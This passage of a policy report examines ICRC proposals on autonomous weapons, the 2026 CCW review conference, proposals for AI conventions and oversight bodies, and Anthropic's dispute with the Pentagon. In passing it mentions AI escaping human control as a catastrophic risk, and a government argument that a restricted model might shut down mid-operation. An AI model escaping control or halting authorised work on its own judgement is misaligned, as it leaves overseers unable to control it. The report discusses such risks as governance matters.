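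| ICRC recommendation of 2021 | Rolling text, December 2025 | Draft report, July 2026 | Chair's summary, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban unpredictable weapons | Bans use if the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires | Keeps a ban of this kind; also requires predictability and explainability | Use and anticipated effects must be understandable |
| Ban weapons that target people | No such ban | No such ban | Not mentioned |
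| Limit targets, for example to military objectives by nature | States should restrict use to "military objects" | Restriction removed | Not mentioned |
| Limit duration, area and scale; require supervision | States should limit all three and ensure timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism | Requires human judgement and control, with specific measures | Requires human judgement and control and specifies how |

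The December wording on unpredictable weapons is close to the ICRC's aim, but it prohibits only their use, whereas the ICRC also wants to stop states from developing them. The phrase "as required by IHL" ties the ban to existing law. The text also says that states should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning". This covers systems that learn after activation but would not cover a recognition system that its developers had stopped updating.

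The restriction on targets was weaker than the ICRC's account suggests. The ICRC wrote that the rolling texts of May and December 2025 restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. But the December text referred only to "military objects", a term IHL does not define, and a government could argue that a bus full of soldiers is one. The December text also said that states "should" apply the restriction, which made it only a recommendation, and it was later dropped.

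In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to restore the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature and to add a ban on targeting people. The chair mentioned neither in his summary of the September report. The ban was very probably left out of the report, since it would have been the most important new rule in the text and the chair would hardly have omitted it from his summary. It is less certain whether the limit on targets was restored, because a summary can omit a clause. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the Group had deleted important paragraphs, but did not say which ones. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, though it considered the text a sufficient foundation for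 negotiations.

The definition changed too. The December text covered weapons even when armies used them only to injure people or destroy objects. The September text refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which on its face is narrower than the ICRC's own definition. It may be broader in other respects, because, as Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it no longer requires a system's parts to be "functionally integrated". A sensor network might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could feed data to it, and states might have to review the network's legality.

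The drafts can match the ICRC's proposals without the ICRC having influenced them. For example, the December text contains a version of the Martens Clause, which the ICRC wanted in a treaty's preamble, but the wording comes almost unchanged from the preamble of the CCW, which states adopted in 1980. The list of limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements is better evidence of influence, because it closely follows the ICRC's list. But campaigners and sympathetic governments had also argued for similar limits, and armed forces already applied some of them.

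Stronger evidence would be a delegation that changed its position after talks with the ICRC, or a negotiator who credited the ICRC with a particular clause. The drafts do show that governments most readily accepted rules that restate or clarify existing law, while the two requests that would have added most to that law made the least progress. The ICRC may have helped states agree on the rules they accepted, but they might have agreed without its help.

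### The review conference of November 2026

In a June advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to use the CCW's review conference in November to start negotiating a new protocol. Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. By then the 2026 deadline was almost certainly out of reach, and they asked for negotiations to begin. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the appeal called for bans on both unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons, so the secretary-general was publicly supporting the ICRC's two main prohibitions.

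Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations before the conference. They wanted to finish within a year, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to Swiss press coverage cited in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

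Russia had said in September that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It was willing to renew the expert group only as a forum for discussion. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines and that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda.

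China supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone, but did not say whether the rules should be binding. European governments disagreed about how far to go. Austria argued that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would solve nothing, and Belgium and Ireland joined its proposal for negotiations. The United Kingdom wanted a mandate that could attract broad support and preserve the September consensus, and did not call for a treaty.

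Delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. Over two years, states will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus, and it may or may not be legally binding. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The Group's 2022 mandate also used "elaborate", but for "possible measures" rather than an instrument, so the new wording is a modest step forward.

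Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate significant progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. In August it had asked for treaty negotiations in 2027.

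Well over a third of all states now support a treaty. Finnemore and Sikkink expect a new norm to approach its tipping point when a third of states support it. But the United States and Russia, two of the states whose agreement matters most, still oppose binding rules. When the landmine campaigners faced such opposition, they left the CCW. In 2020, the researchers in Hamburg and Munich advised against doing the same for autonomous weapons, partly because only 30 states supported a ban and no influential government was leading the effort. That objection is weaker now that support has more than tripled and seven governments have put forward a joint proposal. But a treaty negotiated outside the CCW could still enter into force without the countries building many of the weapons.

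## Proposals for a similar body or convention for AI

The reputation of the ICRC and the Geneva Conventions has also inspired proposals that have little to do with weapons. Some people want a treaty like the Conventions for cyberspace or AI, some want a neutral organisation, and others campaign for a few firm limits on AI. Few of these proposals copy the ICRC itself. Writers on AI looking for an institution to imitate usually choose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science.

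### Conventions, neutral bodies and red lines

The best-known call for a new convention, Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), concerned cyberattacks. It proposed a treaty under which governments would stop hacking private companies and critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to vendors instead of stockpiling them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, modeled the treaty on the Fourth Geneva Convention but wanted it to protect civilians from state attacks in peacetime.

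Smith gave technology companies the role of the Red Cross because their staff are usually the first to respond to an attack. *Microsoft's Smith adds 'cyber Red Cross' to his 'digital Geneva Convention' call* (Waterman, 2017) reported a speech in which he compared them to army medics who treat the wounded of every side. But armies spare medics because they stay out of the fighting, and a company that sells software to one army profits from one side. Smith modelled the organisation that his treaty would create on the IAEA. It would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible, while the ICRC normally keeps its findings private. Governments have not negotiated the treaty.

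The researchers Elaine Korzak and Herbert Lin proposed a "cyber-ICRC" that is closer to the original ICRC. Its staff would help victims recover from cyberattacks, MeriTalk reported, but would not say who was behind an attack or collect intelligence for governments. The CyberPeace Institute, a Geneva organisation founded in 2019 with money from Microsoft and other donors, does some of this work by helping humanitarian groups defend themselves. It also publishes analyses of attacks, so it is less discreet than the body Korzak and Lin proposed.

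Calls for a "Geneva Convention for AI" have little in common with the original Conventions beyond the name. Chavali, Johnson and Denning, writing in the computing magazine *Ubiquity*, compared AI regulation in the European Union, the United States, China, India and Canada and found it fragmented. They want such a convention to guide common principles and cross-border rules on matters such as transparency and professional oversight. Their treaty would set product and professional standards, mostly for peacetime, whereas the 1949 Conventions protect defined groups of people from an enemy.

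Kaspersen and Wallach (2023), in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, suggested a "neutral technical organization" to work out which laws and standards have the widest acceptance. Alongside it, a Global AI Observatory would keep registers of AI systems and of the harm they cause. Unlike the ICRC, which is neutral between enemies at war, the technical organisation would be neutral between competing standards. Kaspersen and Wallach acknowledged that they had not worked out how to establish or maintain its neutrality.

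Campaigners for agreed limits on AI ask for less institutional structure. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on verifiable and enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Its supporters launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with backing from more than 200 prominent people, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

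The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, which the think tank Strategic Foresight Group proposed in July 2026, would set minimum safeguards against AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and AI that permanently escapes human control. Its supporters do not want a central regulator. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, they argue that countries without leading AI companies still have leverage through their markets, energy and public purchasing. Greminger (2026), who heads one of the organisations that hosted the launch, called the compact a "rather light form of regulation" in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies also hosted the launch, but it is separate from the ICRC, so its involvement does not amount to the ICRC's endorsement.

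### The bodies that AI proposals usually copy

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions: a scientific commission, a standards organisation that might also monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint safety research project. Its summary lists about a dozen precedents, including the IPCC, the IAEA and the physics laboratory CERN, but not the ICRC. In *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (2023), Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues also favoured a panel to inform policymakers and the public.

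*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz chose works that make this comparison, so their number does not show how common it is. But she notes that nuclear models appear to dominate proposals about catastrophic risk and international security.

| | ICRC | IAEA | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Protects and assists victims of war; promotes and helps develop IHL | Checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons; promotes peaceful nuclear technology | Assesses published climate research |
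| Who runs it | A private association of Swiss citizens | Member states | Member states |
| What it examines | The treatment of detainees and other people affected by war | Nuclear material and sites, under agreements with states | Scientific studies |
| What it does with its findings | Normally tells the responsible authority in private | Reports breaches to its board, which can refer them to the UN Security Council | Publishes them, with summaries that governments approve line by line |
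| Possible AI counterpart | A neutral body that helps people harmed by AI | An inspectorate for AI developers and data centres | A scientific panel on AI |

States have begun to create an equivalent of the IPCC for AI. The UN General Assembly has created an Independent Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. At the Dialogue, the secretary-general called for worldwide controls, according to UN News' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). An inspectorate would be harder to create. Critics cited by Hatz point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology.

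Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when it fails, because people learn which policies will not carry over. The comparison with the ICRC can help in the same way. AI may create a need for a body that assists victims and carries messages between enemies, which inspectors and scientific panels do not normally do. For example, if an AI system accidentally damaged another country's power grid, a trusted intermediary might help convince that country that it was not under attack.

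### What an AI body would need

The ICRC works under conditions that an AI body would mostly lack. It has a mandate from states, although its founders began without one in 1863. An AI body could also start privately and earn recognition later. But a warring state controls its own prison camps and can open them to delegates, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A treaty binds states, so each government would also have to pass a law requiring its companies to cooperate. For the most advanced systems, the consent of the United States and China would matter most.

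The ICRC can also remind governments of law they have already accepted in the 1949 Conventions. No comparable treaty covers AI, although IHL already applies to its use in war. Supporters of the Global Compact argue that national policies are converging on safety tests, protection of the most advanced models and reporting of incidents. This could make a treaty easier to negotiate, but a government can repeal its own policy without breaking a promise to other states.

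ICRC staff meet people harmed by war, which is how the organisation gathered its evidence on landmines. People harmed by AI are harder to find. Someone refused a loan may not know that software made the decision, and a body trying to prevent a catastrophe has no victims to interview yet. Much of the evidence is in logs and models that companies control. An AI body would therefore need access to systems as well as people, and Ho and colleagues warn that even a safety research project might struggle to get access to the systems.

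AI companies have trade secrets and fear lawsuits, so they might tell a discreet organisation about failures that they would hide from a regulator. But the plan for a Global AI Observatory, by Geoff Mulgan and colleagues, calls for a shared database of incidents, an annual report and rewards for whistleblowers. This openness makes sense because, although a private warning can stop a prison governor from mistreating detainees, a flaw in one AI model may affect millions of users and may also exist in other developers' models.

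Getting all sides to accept such a body would be harder still. In many wars between states, both sides have soldiers in enemy hands, so both gain when the ICRC visits prisoners. Rivals in AI have no such obvious reason to let outsiders in. Hatz recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which states would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. In one account she cites, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, wants the European Union to lead a new organisation, which could arouse similar suspicion in Washington and Beijing. Greminger is more hopeful, arguing that rivals may cooperate if they fear the same thing. He says the United States and China are apparently exploring ways to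 keep the most powerful models away from malign actors.

Even the ICRC relies on governments for much of its funding. An AI body would also depend on companies for much of its money, computing power and expertise. Two of the seven people who proposed the AI safety panel in 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, were running AI companies at the time. Companies know their systems best, so it makes sense to consult them, but Kaspersen and Wallach would give them no final say over rules or enforcement. Governments could charge all the large developers a compulsory fee, so that none could withdraw its money after an unwelcome finding.

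A narrow task would make several of these conditions easier to meet. An organisation that only helped hospitals recover from AI failures, for instance, would need little new law and no access to companies' most valuable secrets. But it would do little about the extreme risks that motivate most of the proposals.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private companies build the systems, so a company can try to set a norm itself by refusing to sell for certain uses. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did this in a dispute with the US Department of Defense.

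The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems.

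Anthropic argued that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It did not object to the weapons in principle, saying they "may prove critical for our national defense" and offering to work with the department on making them more reliable. More reliable AI could therefore remove Anthropic's objection, but not the ICRC's ethical objection to machines that target people.

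The government held that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. The government also said it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models, and argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

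The courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, though it accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

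On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

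Neither court had to decide whether armies should use autonomous weapons. But Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at a hearing before the appeals ruling, two judges suggested that AI's unpredictability helped justify the government's caution about Anthropic. The ICRC uses unpredictability to argue for restricting weapons, whereas here it counted against a company that wanted restrictions.

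The case also shows how little one company can enforce. Anthropic could not see directly how the department used Claude and had no technical means of blocking the two prohibited uses. An inspector who visited only the developer would have had the same problem. Anthropic could withhold its product, but in January Hegseth had ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts, so a competitor that accepted the clause could take Anthropic's place. Binding other companies to the same restrictions would require a law or a treaty.

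### Neutrality and broken rules

The ICRC's own record raises a doubt about the model, because lobbying for a treaty may strain its neutrality. The Red Cross principle of neutrality rules out taking sides in hostilities or engaging in political controversies. Yet in August 2026 the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general told governments that "states cannot afford to remain passive" (Keaten, 2026, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

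The next month the ICRC co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Elders (a group of former leaders) and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Ministers and UN officials there urged states to start treaty negotiations in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia and the United States opposed binding rules, and the ICRC needs both countries' cooperation to reach people in wartime.

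The ICRC can reply that states gave it the task of preparing new law, and that a rule that applies to every army favors no side in any war. In practice, though, a ban most disadvantages the countries that have invested most in the weapons. The landmine campaign suggests that governments can tolerate this kind of advocacy. The United States rejected the 1997 treaty that the ICRC promoted but still let ICRC delegates visit detainees at Guantánamo Bay from 2002. Appearing alongside campaigners is riskier than submitting a legal paper, because a government may attribute the campaigners' other views to the ICRC. A new AI body would not have the ICRC's long record of service, and might have to choose between campaigning and access. The IPCC avoids this problem by not recommending policies.

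The other doubt is whether the Conventions work, since armies and armed groups often break them. Public criticism from the ICRC has not obviously helped. According to research on the Bosnian war quoted by the USC Center on Public Diplomacy (2017), the ICRC voiced concern publicly 13 times, 11 of them quite mildly, and the killing did not fall in the following weeks. But the ICRC tended to speak after massacres, when the violence may already have been escalating, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had stayed silent. The research also did not measure the effect of its private work.

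Studies of whether the laws of war change behaviour have reached mixed results. *Covenants without the Sword* (Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco, 2006) found no evidence that states which had signed the treaties on the laws of war deliberately killed fewer civilians than other states. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (James Morrow, 2007) found that the treaties had some effect, especially when both sides had ratified them and each could expect the other to respond in kind. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians. *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), an ICRC study of fighters, concluded that teaching them the law influences them more when it is linked to their own values.

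Morrow's results suggest that rules work better when a government controls the conduct directly than when thousands of soldiers must each obey. If the same is true of AI, limits on how a few large companies train their most powerful models would be easier to uphold than limits on what millions of users do with them. But states can respond in kind only if they detect a violation, and secret work on software is harder to detect than a gas attack.

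### The ICRC's view of wider AI governance

The ICRC's own statements on AI governance focus on war. In his 2025 speech at a conference in Wuzhen, China, Staehelin asked that debates about AI rules cover military as well as peaceful uses, and that human control and judgement be an overarching principle. He did not propose a new institution. His request to include military uses addresses a gap, because the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

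Staehelin was also concerned about uses of AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover. Software that recommends targets can speed up a war beyond the pace of human decisions, and AI could influence decisions about nuclear weapons. He did not oppose AI itself, and said the ICRC uses it in its humanitarian work. On 24 November 2026, three days after the Geneva conference ended, Spoljaric (2026) took the same principle of human control to the UN Security Council in *No weapon, technology or method of war* and applied it to every technology used in fighting.
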